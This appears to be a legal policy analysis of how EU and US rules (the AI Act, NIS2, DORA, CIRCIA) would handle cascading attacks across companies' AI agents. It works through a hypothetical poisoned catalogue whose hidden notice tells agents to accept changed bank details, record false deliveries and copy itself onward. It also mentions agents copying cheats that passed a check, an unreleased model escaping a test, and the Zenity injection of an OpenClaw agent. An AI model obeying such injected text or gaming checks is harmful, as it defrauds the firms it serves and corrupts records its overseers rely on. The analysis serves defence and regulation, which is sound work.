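Whether the exemption in Article 2(8) applies may depend largely on when each model was placed on the market. The exemption ends at that point, so a company that tested a released model could not easily rely on it. The Next Web describes one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship, which suggests that it may already have been available. The wording supports applying the exemption to a model that had never left the company.

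Article 2(6) separately exempts AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. A developer could hardly claim this exemption for a model it also planned to sell. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, weighs the arguments on both exemptions and concludes that it remains an open question how far the Act covers models a company uses only internally.

The exemption would not matter in most agent cascades, because they would involve products already on sale. But if an unreleased model escaped from a test and hijacked other companies' agents, the AI Office might lack authority over that model's developer. It could still act against the developers of released models that helped spread the cascade.

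The OpenAI case also exposes a possible gap in the Cyber Resilience Act. The agents exploited an unknown flaw in another company's product two months before reporting became compulsory. If the same thing happened today, the product's maker would have to report the flaw only if a "malicious actor" had exploited it. It is unclear whether that term covers an agent that nobody told to attack anyone.

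### Voluntary commitments in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of either law. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. This was the same interruption that worried the ESRB. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

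Leading AI companies made further voluntary commitments in an accord signed at the White House on 29 September. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors might notice weak test environments like those behind the break-ins, but they would have no particular reason to look at a logistics firm whose purchasing agent runs on one of these companies' models.

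### The connections between agents

Each instrument attaches its duties to a different part of an agent network:

| Instrument | Part it regulates | How far it covers connections between agents |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, rules for the most capable models | Model | Developers must assess systemic risks, which may include chain reactions |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Agent as a product, and the organisation that deploys it | Providers must consider misuse through other AI systems |
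| Cyber Resilience Act | Software product | From December 2027, products must limit harm to the availability of other devices' and networks' services |
| US executive order and accord | Model, through voluntary commitments | No specific commitment |

The Cyber Resilience Act's requirement is the only one in the table that directly protects other people's systems from a product. It was a sensible response to hijacked cameras and routers that flood websites with traffic, but it protects only availability, which an agent cascade may not affect.

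None of these rules makes anyone responsible for the connection between agents. If a manufacturer's purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent exchange a poisoned order, the AI Act may cover the two models and the Cyber Resilience Act may cover the two programs, but all four could still comply. If neither agent is high-risk, the AI Act does not require the two companies that connected them to check what passes between them.

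Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider should begin by listing everything its agent does externally, including its data flows and the systems it connects to. If an authority could collect and combine these lists, it would have a first draft of the map that NIS2 authorities and CISA lack. The draft would show the connections that providers planned for, but not those that customers add when they put an agent into a group chat or give it a new tool.

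## One agent cascade taken through the existing rules

The following hypothetical case shows how these laws work together and where they leave gaps. Every company, time and amount in it is invented.

### A poisoned catalogue

A Belgian furniture maker with 180 staff uses an AI agent to place orders and approve invoices. Neither annex of NIS2 lists furniture. One Monday morning, the agent reads a product catalogue from a supposed new supplier. The catalogue contains hidden text that looks like a routine invoicing notice. The notice includes instructions for agents to accept changes of bank details without checking, record the related deliveries as received, and attach the notice to every document they send. The agent saves these instructions in its working rules.

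*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) assumes the same kind of attacker, one who controls only text and wants an agent with real authority, such as a payment key, to redirect a payout.

| Time in Brussels | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The furniture maker's agent adopts the notice. |
| 09:30 | Its orders infect agents at three suppliers: a Polish hinge maker with 35 staff, a Dutch chemicals company with 300 staff, and a Spanish company with 120 staff that hosts ordering agents for 900 businesses. |
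| 11:30 | A payment file from the Spanish company infects the payments agent of a mid-sized German bank. |
| 15:00 | A delivery notice from the Dutch company infects the ordering agent of a water utility in Ohio. The agent records a shipment of treatment chemicals that has not arrived. |
| 16:00 | The bank's fraud team notices 70 payments, worth €60,000 in total, from 22 unrelated firms to the same new account. |

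The speed of the cascade is an assumption. Researchers have made attacks spread through several agents in tests, but nobody has measured how long an attack would take to spread between real companies.

### The furniture maker and its suppliers

At 09:00 nobody knows about the attack. Even if the furniture maker's staff noticed it, NIS2 would not require them to tell anyone, because it does not list the company's sector. The AI Act's high-risk rules would not apply either. According to Nannini and colleagues, agents that process invoices and trigger payments become high-risk only if they assess creditworthiness.

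Data protection law covers companies of every size and sector, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) calls the law's security duties "near-universal". If the agent had altered or leaked personal data, the furniture maker might have to tell the Belgian data protection authority within 72 hours of finding out. But a supplier's changed bank details may involve no personal data.

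No authority could use NIS2 to make the furniture maker or the Polish hinge maker disconnect its agent. The hinge maker is too small to be covered and is also in an unlisted sector.

The Dutch chemicals company is an important entity under NIS2 and must report a significant incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. Its services run normally and it has lost no money, so it has to report only if its agent could cause considerable damage to others. A missing delivery at a waterworks might qualify, but the company would first have to discover the infection and link it to the missing delivery.

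The Spanish company probably counts as a cloud provider. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets more precise thresholds for cloud companies and other digital businesses. Suppose that by noon, agents working for 36 of the company's 900 customers have false delivery records. If the company suspects a malicious act, it must report any such compromise of its service's data, however few users are affected. Otherwise, it must report the compromise only if it affects more than 5% of the service's users in the EU or more than a million of them, whichever is smaller. If each customer counts as one user, 36 customers are 4%, which is below the threshold, so the company's duty to report could depend on whether it recognises the notice as an attack.

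Under the same regulation, a company that receives a tip must assess it promptly, but the reporting period begins only when the company is reasonably certain that a significant incident has occurred. Suppose the bank calls the Spanish company on Monday evening, and the company confirms the infection at 10:00 on Tuesday. Its first report is due by 10:00 on Wednesday, 49 hours after the furniture maker's agent read the catalogue.

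The Dutch and Spanish authorities could order these two companies to warn their customers. It is less certain that the authorities could order them to disconnect an agent, because both companies are important entities, not essential ones.

### The bank

The bank is likely to notice first, because banks already look for suspicious payments. It also has the strictest rules on containment. DORA (text on EUR-Lex) requires financial companies to design network connections that they can cut instantly to prevent contagion. The bank could therefore isolate its payments agent without waiting for an order, though its supervisor could probably also order it to do so.

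The bank has to report the incident only if it is "major". The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) first requires that the incident affect a critical service, which payments clearly are. Malicious, unauthorised access to the systems behind such a service always makes an incident major. Otherwise, the incident normally has to meet two thresholds from a list that includes effects on more than 10% of a day's transactions, a duration of more than 24 hours, media coverage and effects in other member states.

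The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) gives the bank four hours to send its first report after classifying the incident as major, and normally no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If the bank classifies the incident at 19:00 on Monday, it must report by 23:00. The Bundesbank's *Digital operational resilience Act (DORA)* explains that reports in Germany go to the financial supervisor BaFin, which forwards them to the Bundesbank (the country's central bank) and others. The ESRB might hear about the case from them, but €60,000 in misdirected payments at one bank is far from a systemic risk.

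DORA also requires the bank to map its exposure to other financial companies, its connections to technology suppliers and the links between its own systems. The Spanish company only sends payment files on behalf of the bank's business customers, so it may not appear on that map, even though it infected the bank.

### The water utility

The utility's records show a full delivery, so its staff may not notice the problem until someone checks the tank. The utility does not have to report to CISA until the CIRCIA rule takes effect, though Mascellino notes that a federal programme can protect voluntary reports from disclosure. A single incident at a utility can already require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*.

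CISA could not order the utility to disconnect its agent, but if CISA knew about the attack, it could tell the utility what to look for. Under NIS2, European authorities must alert other affected countries, but not the United States. The first warning might come from the Dutch company, because NIS2 requires companies to tell customers how to protect themselves from a significant threat, and this duty is not limited to customers in the EU.

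The existing rules don't require anyone to warn the Polish hinge maker. On Tuesday, its agent could send an order confirmation that reinfects the furniture maker's agent just after the staff have cleaned it.

### The five questions applied to the case

The table includes DORA because the bank follows it instead of NIS2's reporting rules.

| Question | ESRB | NIS2 | DORA | CISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
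| What harm does it protect against? | Disruption of the financial system, which does not occur here | Compromised data or services, which occur at several companies | Harm to the bank's systems, data and payments, which occurs | Nationally debilitating harm, which one utility's missing delivery does not cause |
| Whom does it cover? | The financial system as a whole | The Dutch and Spanish companies, but not the Belgian or Polish ones | The bank | The utility, which can ask for help |
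| What must organisations report? | Nothing directly | Significant incidents, within 24 hours of awareness | Major incidents, within 4 hours of classification and normally 24 hours of awareness | Nothing yet; qualifying incidents within 72 hours under the pending rule |
| What threshold triggers action? | A significant systemic risk; not met | Met by the Spanish company if it suspects malice; arguable for the Dutch one | Met if the attack counts as unauthorised access; otherwise uncertain | None for voluntary help; uncertain under the pending rule |
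| What can the body order? | Nothing from companies | Warnings to customers; disconnection is less certain | The supervisor could probably order disconnection, and the bank must be able to do it itself | Nothing from the utility |

### Whether misusing valid permissions is an incident

Most of these duties apply only if an incident has occurred, and it is not obvious that one has. Every agent used permissions its owner had given it, and the attacker did not steal a password or exploit an ordinary software bug.

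The available legal commentary does not settle whether a company has to report the hijacking of an agent as an incident, and neither of the two law firm articles cited here considers it. Mishcon de Reya notes that a hijacked agent acts against its user's intentions "while using its own legitimate permissions", and lists laws that may apply. Heuking's *When AI Is Hijacked* (2026) discusses the AI Act and liability.

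One reading is that no incident occurred because the agents' actions were authorised. The furniture maker allowed its agent to change bank details, and the agent changed them. If an employee had done the same after believing a forged letter, many companies would call it fraud rather than a cyber incident. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on input from 23 experts to work out what reports on compromised agents should contain. They point out that an agent can faithfully carry out a dangerous instruction from a trusted, authenticated user. Whether this counts as a security incident depends on which threats the system is supposed to withstand. A cascade raises a similar problem because every agent after the first receives its instructions from a business partner it trusts.

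Some of the legal wording supports this narrow reading. Under DORA's rules, a loss of data integrity involves a "non-authorised modification". The US definition of an incident (6 U.S.C. § 650) covers events that jeopardise information or systems "without lawful authority".

The other reading depends on what happened to the data. Under NIS2, an incident requires compromised data or services, but not an attacker or a break-in. Companies must also protect themselves against all hazards, which the European Commission says include human error and insider threats. An employee who misuses valid access rights is therefore already a security concern.

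The comparison with a deceived employee also has a weakness, because an agent is part of the company's computer system. The Commission's regulation for digital businesses treats "users" of a system as people or organisations, which leaves out software agents. An attacker who hijacks an agent has therefore taken control of part of the system, not just tricked one of its users. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly describes prompt injection, in technical terms, as a way of bypassing authorisation, because someone without permission causes the agent to use its own permissions.

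The broad reading is more convincing under NIS2, at least once an agent has changed a record or sent the notice to others. The narrow reading would exclude attacks simply because the attacker used the agent's own permissions. NIS2's definition also covers compromised authenticity, which may avoid the dispute over permissions. DORA's rules link authenticity to whether the source of data is trustworthy, and a hijacked agent is no longer a trustworthy source of orders.

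An agent that has saved the notice but not yet acted on it is harder to classify. The text in its working rules is unauthorised, so the integrity of the company's data may already be compromised. But the company could call this a near miss, which it doesn't have to report. The Commission's rules for digital businesses give some support for treating it as an incident, because they classify an intrusion as significant if the attacker is preparing to disrupt services later. Authorities would most want to hear about infections at this stage, before the agent infects others.

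Even if everyone agrees that an incident occurred, the bank must still decide whether it involved "unauthorised access". The attacker never logged in to the bank's systems, and the notice arrived in an ordinary payment file. If this counts as unauthorised access, the incident is automatically major and the first report is due on Monday night. If it does not, the cross-border effects and a duration of more than 24 hours might together make the incident major, but it does not pass 24 hours until 11:30 on Tuesday. A bank that removed the notice on Monday night might therefore never have to report the incident, even though the notice was still spreading elsewhere.

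According to the Bundesbank's summary, DORA's general definition of an incident requires the event to compromise the security of computer systems. Banks have a separate duty for payment incidents. *Chapter I*, from the law firm Hannes Snellman, reproduces the wording, which covers unplanned events that harm payment data or services, "whether ICT-related or not". The bank could therefore treat the case as a payment incident without deciding whether it was a cyber incident, but it would still have to decide whether the incident was major.

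### The same case without an attacker

Suppose instead that nobody poisoned the catalogue. One of the Spanish company's agents finds that an automatic check accepts any order marked "delivery confirmed", even if nobody has confirmed it. Other agents see the accepted orders and start marking orders the same way, much as agents in Vaid's experiments copied cheats that had passed a check. By the afternoon, all six organisations have false delivery records, and the bank's agent has released payments for goods that never arrived.

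NIS2 could still apply because its definition of an incident does not require an attacker. A company might object that nothing compromised the records, since they were false from the start. The thresholds would also be harder to meet. Without suspected malice, the Spanish company's 36 affected customers would fall below the 5% limit, and the rule that malicious access is always major would no longer apply to the bank. In the United States, the event would probably not be an incident, because the agents would have acted with lawful authority and without outside interference.

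The AI Act distinguishes less between the two versions. Pustozerova and colleagues note that its duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems depends on harm, not on whether someone compromised the system. This suits copied behaviour better than a definition based on intrusion, but a report would come only after the harm. The duty would not apply here anyway, because ordering agents are not normally high-risk. The EU has also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

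Investigators would struggle to name a cause. Final reports under NIS2 and DORA are supposed to include one, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that harm can come from the interaction between components that each work as expected. A national response team would also have no injected text to circulate, so it could only describe the behaviour and ask companies to look for it.

### Where the existing rules fit

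The rules on cross-border alerts fit the case well. Once the Spanish company reports, its national authorities should inform the other affected member states and ENISA without undue delay. The bank's first report must list the countries affected and, if known, where the incident came from. If the authorities treat the infections as one large-scale incident, the EU's crisis network could also become involved.

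Existing rules could also help with common exposures. Suppose four of the six agents run on the same hosted model. Its developer could block the notice for all four at once, which no national authority could do. The bank's register of technology suppliers might help identify the developer, and an EU-wide assessment under NIS2 could have identified the shared dependence before the attack. But if the developer had followed the AI Act, the AI Office could not easily make it intervene.

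Supplier duties fit only some of the links in the cascade. Companies under NIS2 should examine the Spanish company before connecting their agents to its service, and the Spanish company should put security terms in its contracts with its direct suppliers. But the furniture maker infected its suppliers, and the Spanish company infected a bank that its customers use. Only the water utility's infection came from its supplier, and NIS2 does not apply to the utility.

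### Where they do not fit

The rules cover firms by sector and size, so they leave out the furniture maker, where the chain began, and the hinge maker. Authorities might therefore first learn of the attack from the bank, which was three steps from the poisoned catalogue.

The thresholds mostly measure loss of service, money or data at one organisation. No service stopped in the first seven hours of the case. The Commission's rules count small incidents together only within one company. For digital businesses, incidents with the same apparent cause become one significant incident if they occur at least twice in six months and together cost more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. If 60 companies each lose €20,000 to the same notice, these rules don't combine their losses, which total €1.2 million.

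The deadlines also allow days for reporting technical details, while the notice reached all six organisations in six hours. If the bank sends its first report at 23:00 on Monday, its next one, which should include any technical traces of the attack, is due by 23:00 on Thursday. The Spanish company has until 10:00 on Friday to send the same kind of information. Both could send it sooner, but the authorities might not receive the wording of the notice for more than three days.

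Finally, no authority would see the connections between the agents. BaFin would know about the bank, and the Spanish response team about the hosting company, but neither company's report has to list the other agents that exchanged messages with the infected one. Belgium and Poland might receive no company reports, so investigators would have to start in the middle of the chain and work backwards.

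Better records would help them. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording who delegated each task, which identity an agent used and what messages passed between agents. They also warn that clocks on different systems may disagree, which could make it hard to tell who infected whom when infections are minutes apart. A compromised agent might also alter its own logs. Many companies are probably far from keeping such records. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, cites a Deloitte report in which only 21% of organisations claimed to have a mature governance model for AI agents. Neither NIS2 nor the AI Act's high-risk rules would require the furniture maker to keep these records.

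## Extending existing mandates or writing a new one

Lawmakers could respond to a case like the poisoned catalogue by interpreting current law broadly through guidance, amending it, or writing a separate mandate for agent networks. They could also have cyber, financial and AI authorities coordinate without giving them new powers.

### Guidance under current law

Issuing guidance would be quickest. The European Commission could state that a hijacked agent counts as an incident under NIS2 even if it used only its own permissions. Financial supervisors could state that instructions injected into a bank's agent count as unauthorised access. The German bank would then have to report on Monday night, whereas under a narrow reading of the existing rules it might never have to report. Guidance could also treat any text with instructions for agents to copy it into every document as sufficient reason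 to suspect malice, so the Spanish company would have to report once it found the notice.

Supervisors are already working within existing mandates. After the ESRB's June warning, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities began clarifying what they expect of companies under existing rules, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026). In the United States, the revised supervisory guidance SR 26-2 keeps the principle that banks must manage risk across interacting models, as *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) explains. A supervisor could apply that principle to a bank's own agents now, but not to its customers' agents.

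Expertise is another reason to rely on existing bodies. Few people can read an injected instruction and trace where it went, and those in government probably work mostly in cyber security teams. CISA is already short of staff, and a new body would compete with it for the same specialists. If agents are IT systems, as the allied agencies say in their guidance, there is little reason to split those teams.

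But guidance cannot bring the furniture maker or the hinge maker under NIS2, or give an authority a power it doesn't have by law. A court could also reject the broad reading, perhaps years after companies had begun to follow it.

### Amending NIS2

Lawmakers can add businesses to NIS2's list, as the European Commission proposed in January 2026 for providers of European Digital Identity Wallets, which let people identify themselves electronically. The proposal would cover these providers whatever their size, and would make them essential entities because an incident affecting a wallet could have a broad impact. The same reasoning applies to a company that hosts ordering agents for 900 businesses. If lawmakers added agent platforms on these terms, the Spanish authority would clearly have the power to order the hosting company to disconnect its agents, and the law would also cover a host with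 30 staff.

Two other parts of the proposal could serve as models. The proposal would cover all types of undersea data cable operators, because some are outside NIS2. A similar rule for agents could cover anyone who runs a marketplace for add-ons or a registry of tools, whatever else they do. The proposal would also oblige the Commission to make companies report whether they detected a ransomware attack and how it got in. A similar rule for agents could make companies report the injected text and list the organisations whose agents had received it. Investigators could then follow the chain forwards from the Spanish company.

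An amendment could also let authorities add up linked incidents at different companies, as the American CIRCIA law does, so that many small losses would count as one large event.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, overlook risks from interactions between agents. It proposes broader risk assessments, closer coordination between the two laws and explicit coverage of collective harms.

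The timing is convenient for adding a new category of business, since in June 2026 the European Parliament was still preparing its first-reading position on the NIS2 proposal. However, the proposal is meant to simplify the law. It would exempt small providers of domain name services and electricity producers with a capacity of 1 megawatt or less, so adding a category would go against its aim.

A category such as "agent platform" might also become outdated quickly. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises the AI Act for classifying systems by their intended use and models mainly by the computing power used to train them, which it considers unsuitable for agents. An owner can give an agent a new tool and a new job in an afternoon, and ordinary software can become an agent platform just as fast. Adding platforms would still leave out the furniture maker. Covering every company that uses an agent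 would include it, but NIS2's full set of security duties would be a heavy burden for a firm that uses an agent only to order hinges.

### Coordination without new powers

In the furniture maker's case, BaFin could pass on the wording of the notice once the bank found it, the AI Office could ask the model's developer to block it, and CISA could warn the Ohio utility. A standing arrangement could bring these authorities together on Monday evening. None of them would need a new power, provided that confidentiality rules allowed the exchange.

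The EU-SCICF already does this for financial authorities. When the ESRB surveyed crisis frameworks for its 2022 report, it found none at EU level that focused on both technical issues and financial stability. It argued that authorities had to create the links before a crisis and agree on common terms. Common terms would also help with agents, because one authority might call the poisoned notice phishing and another might call it a software fault.

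The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier AI models* (June 2026) calls for a coordinated response from AI providers, software makers, security firms, open-source maintainers, financial institutions and authorities. The EU's Cyber Blueprint, a recommendation, sets out how to manage a cyber crisis in any sector or organisation. It could therefore cover a furniture maker, but it deals with large-scale incidents, and the furniture maker's case might never become one.

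Coordination can be slow to arrange. The ESRB recommended the financial framework in December 2021. The supervisory authorities had until July 2025 to deliver their final report on implementing part of the recommendation, according to the ESRB's *Summary compliance report* (2026). The framework became operational in 2025, according to PwC Legal's *Joint Committee of the ESAs Annual Report 2025* (2026). Finextra's *ESAs establish framework to strengthen coordination in case of systemic cyber incidents* reports that further development would depend on resources. The ESRB also warned that many frameworks could leave authorities disagreeing about which to follow.

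Authorities can also share only what they know, so they have nothing to discuss until the bank's fraud team notices the payments at 16:00. Even then, none of the authorities could order the Polish hinge maker to disconnect its agent.

### Three tiers of control

The argument for a separate mandate is that failures can arise between organisations, where nobody is in control. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute (2026) give the fullest account of this problem in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. They sort uses of agents into three tiers, according to the minimum set of common rules that binds any two interacting agents.

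| Tier | Common rules | Basis for trust | Who can act | Risks that become important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | The organisation knows each agent's origin | That organisation | Misunderstandings, spreading errors, false agreement between agents |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept a shared framework | The framework vouches for participants | Each organisation for its own agents, and the framework for what passes between them | Infections that cross company boundaries, collusion, overuse of shared resources |
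| Open environments | No central authority, though some participants adopt voluntary standards | Verification, or no trust at all | Each organisation for its own agents, with collective action for the rest | Fake identities, capture of shared infrastructure, agents that copy themselves |

Risks accumulate from one tier to the next. A company's in-house coding agents are in the first tier, a marketplace with binding rules for sellers' agents is in the second, and an agent that picks tools from a public registry is in the third. A company can change tiers without noticing. If it builds a customer service agent for people and a customer connects their own agent to it, the company no longer governs the whole system.

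The furniture maker and its suppliers have contracts for goods but no shared rules for their agents, so most of their links probably belong in the open tier. Reid and colleagues suggest that participants in a shared framework could label each instruction with its origin and keep the label through every handover. Such labels would have pointed investigators to the catalogue. They also suggest a waiting period before transactions clear, and even a day's delay might have saved the €60,000.

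In the open tier, they find several functions that no existing actor performs.

| Function | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying agents | Technical standards for digital identities | A widely trusted issuer, and a reliable way to cancel the identity of a long-running agent |
| Checking reputations | Methods for recording past conduct | A system that resists both fake identities and agents' tendency to pass on praise more than criticism |
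| Stopping a cascade | Circuit breakers for financial markets and ways to undo changes in a software registry | A way to halt activity across platforms, and legal protection for whoever does it |
| Monitoring all agents | Early research methods | An operator with a view of the whole population |
| Keeping messages readable | Agents that currently reason in human language | Anyone responsible for keeping it that way |

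They identify related problems in the other tiers. Public databases collect well-known failures, but nobody gathers the subtler ones that companies discover internally. Nobody is clearly responsible for making different vendors' identity systems work together, and shared test environments for agents from several companies are still under development. Some harms result from a combination of individually reasonable actions, so the victim has no obvious party to hold responsible.

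Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations. They leave it to lawyers and regulators to decide whether existing law can fill the gaps. A gap does not necessarily call for a regulator. For example, websites once lacked a cheap way to prove their identity, and Let's Encrypt largely solved that problem by issuing free certificates automatically. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding might be best placed to organise the equivalent for agents. Money and agreement could do much to fill most of the gaps in the table. Stopping a cascade seems hardest to do without the law, because an operator that interrupts other companies' business needs to know it won't face ruinous lawsuits.

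### The case for a separate mandate

A separate mandate would make one authority responsible for the links between agents. On Monday evening it could demand records from the bank and the Spanish company, trace the notice back to the furniture maker, warn the hinge maker and order all five European companies to isolate their agents. It could not act during the first seven hours, because nobody had noticed the attack.

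Existing tools fit these links poorly, even in finance, where system-wide supervision is most advanced. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that macroprudential instruments focus on human failure rather than failures that emerge between agents. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) notes that a payment between agents may involve AI decisions, crypto-assets, digital resilience and outsourcing, each with its own rules. An authority for agent networks could examine the whole transaction, but it would also add another set of rules and another report for banks to file, while the Council of the EU is trying to streamline cyber reporting.

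The ESRB responded to cyber risk by seeking wider policy objectives rather than a new statute, which supports extending existing mandates. This precedent is limited, because the ESRB was already responsible for a whole system, while no authority outside finance has a comparable responsibility for the networks that agents form.

In industry consultations in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that companies rarely designed agents to work together, and they had not seen any company deliberately connect agents across several business functions. *New report multi-agent risks from advanced AI*, which announces a study by staff of the Cooperative AI Foundation and other researchers, describes the risks as under-appreciated but groups of agents as still relatively rare. A law written now could therefore regulate the wrong thing. But Reid and colleagues also argue that emergency brakes and monitoring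 are cheaper to build while open networks are forming, and may be impossible to add later.

### The object protected and the definition of harm

The law would first have to say what it protects. A good choice might be organisations' ability to rely on what they receive from one another's agents, which is what the furniture maker's suppliers lost. Protecting only the smooth running of agent networks would not be enough, because a network can run smoothly while spreading false delivery records. But protecting reliance in general would be very broad. Companies have always risked relying on careless suppliers, and existing law mostly leaves them to deal with that in their contracts. Limiting the protection to essential services would make it more manageable, but would largely duplicate NIS2 and CISA's remit.

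The definition of harm would have to cover the version of the case in which nobody poisoned the catalogue and the agents copied a bad habit from one another. A definition that does not depend on a breach could have three parts:

1. One organisation's agent influenced what another organisation's agent did.
2. The result harmed someone outside that exchange.
3. No responsible organisation had approved the result.

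The false delivery records would meet this test, but so might some ordinary market behaviour. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by about 36% after stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms were not built on language models and could not communicate explicitly. If agents did the same, drivers would pay more although nobody had broken into anything or ordered a cartel. Competition authorities already deal with high prices, so lawmakers might exclude such cases. But the new authority would then have to identify the kind of harm before it could act.

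Discrimination raises a similar problem. As its title indicates, *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* is about agents that each satisfy their own controls but discriminate as a group. If no single company caused the harm, none could fairly be fined. The law would therefore need to require companies to stop taking part without having to find them at fault.

### A perimeter based on connections

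NIS2 applies to companies based on their sector and size. A mandate based on connections would apply to any company whose agents exchange data or instructions with other organisations' agents. It would cover all six organisations in the case, if the law could apply in Ohio, and soon perhaps most companies in Europe.

The duties would therefore have to vary. A small firm might only have to name a contact person and be able to disconnect its agent on request. A hub, such as a company whose agents deal with more than 100 other organisations, might have to keep detailed records and report quickly. EU financial authorities already single out important suppliers. Under DORA, they published a list of critical technology providers in November 2025, as PwC Legal notes.

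Connections are harder to count than staff because agents can create new ones while they run. Reid and colleagues describe a test in which the security company Zenity Labs injected instructions into an OpenClaw agent, which then opened a new chat connection and accepted messages from an attacker's bot. A company may also not know it is dealing with an agent, because agents can use websites meant for people. The number of agents is also of little use as a measure, since security researchers could link the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to only about 17,000 people.

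Documents are the most awkward case. A law that counted only direct messages would miss infections that spread through shared files, as in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, but one that counted every document an agent might read would treat almost everyone as connected to everyone else. Lawmakers could count only regular exchanges, but that would miss cases like the furniture maker, which caught the infection from a catalogue it had never seen before.

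### Triggers and access to information

The authority's emergency powers would need a trigger. A practical one might be three unrelated organisations reporting the same injected text, or the same unexplained behaviour, within 24 hours. A reproduction number above 1 would be the obvious trigger if anyone had the records to calculate it.

A low threshold would also produce false alarms. If 10,000 companies each have a one percent chance of reporting odd agent behaviour on a given day, the authority will receive about 100 reports a day, and some will look alike by coincidence. A faulty software update, too, could make thousands of agents misbehave in the same way at once.

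Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the trigger conditions for circuit breakers that protect shared resources, so that agents cannot exploit those conditions. That secrecy would be hard to defend in a law, because companies need to know when the state can interrupt their business. Lawmakers could publish the criteria and let a court inspect the exact thresholds in private.

The authority would also need access to company records. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* lists what a supervisor may need to know about a suspicious payment, including whether the agent had a valid mandate, whether someone changed its spending rules beforehand and whether it bypassed a human check. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) proposes that regulators run their own agents to collect anonymised data from many institutions and look for network-wide risks.

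The data would need names to show who had infected whom, but names would expose trade relationships and personal details. One compromise is to replace names with codes and let the authority decode them only after a trigger. The regulator's agents would also create a risk, because they would read material from every institution, including any instructions injected into it. An attacker who hijacked one could do more damage than by hijacking almost any company's agent.

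Records may also become harder to understand. Reid and colleagues cite work by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues on the tension between making agents' messages efficient and keeping them readable to people. A right to inspect logs is of little use if they contain a shorthand that only the agents understand.

### The power to order isolation

An isolation order would disconnect an agent from other organisations' agents while letting it keep working inside its own company. It would have to take effect within minutes, so the company could not have a full hearing first. The law could compensate by limiting each order to 24 hours unless a judge extended it.

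A disconnection order that was too broad could do more harm than the attack. At noon on Monday, the notice had affected 36 of the Spanish company's 900 customers. Disconnecting the whole service would interrupt ordering for the other 864, some of which might supply hospitals. Disconnecting only the 36 would be fairer but might miss undetected infections. The law would probably have to require hubs to be able to isolate individual customers, and require essential services to keep a manual way of ordering.

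The mandate would also have to specify who pays for a mistaken order. If operators bore the cost, they would hesitate to act on their own suspicions, but full immunity would give them little reason to be careful. The authority would need control over reconnection as well, to prevent reinfection.

### Precedence among authorities

Authorities could give conflicting instructions. The new authority might want the German bank's payments agent offline while BaFin wanted it kept running so that wages could go out that evening. Under current EU law, the more specialised rules usually prevail, as DORA does over NIS2 for banks. That principle would not settle this dispute, because DORA is the more specialised law on banks and the new law would be the more specialised one on agents.

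Lawmakers could put the new authority in charge of links between organisations and leave everything inside a company to its usual supervisor. But a bank's payments agent works both inside the bank and with other organisations, and an order to cut its links could stop the bank's payments. The supervisor might therefore need the right to block such an order temporarily if it threatened an essential service. An hour's delay might be enough to arrange a manual alternative, but the attack could keep spreading during that time.

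Reporting needs a similar rule. A single report to the usual authority should count as a report to all the relevant authorities, provided the usual authority passes it on at once. Outside the EU, the new authority would depend on cooperation with bodies such as CISA.
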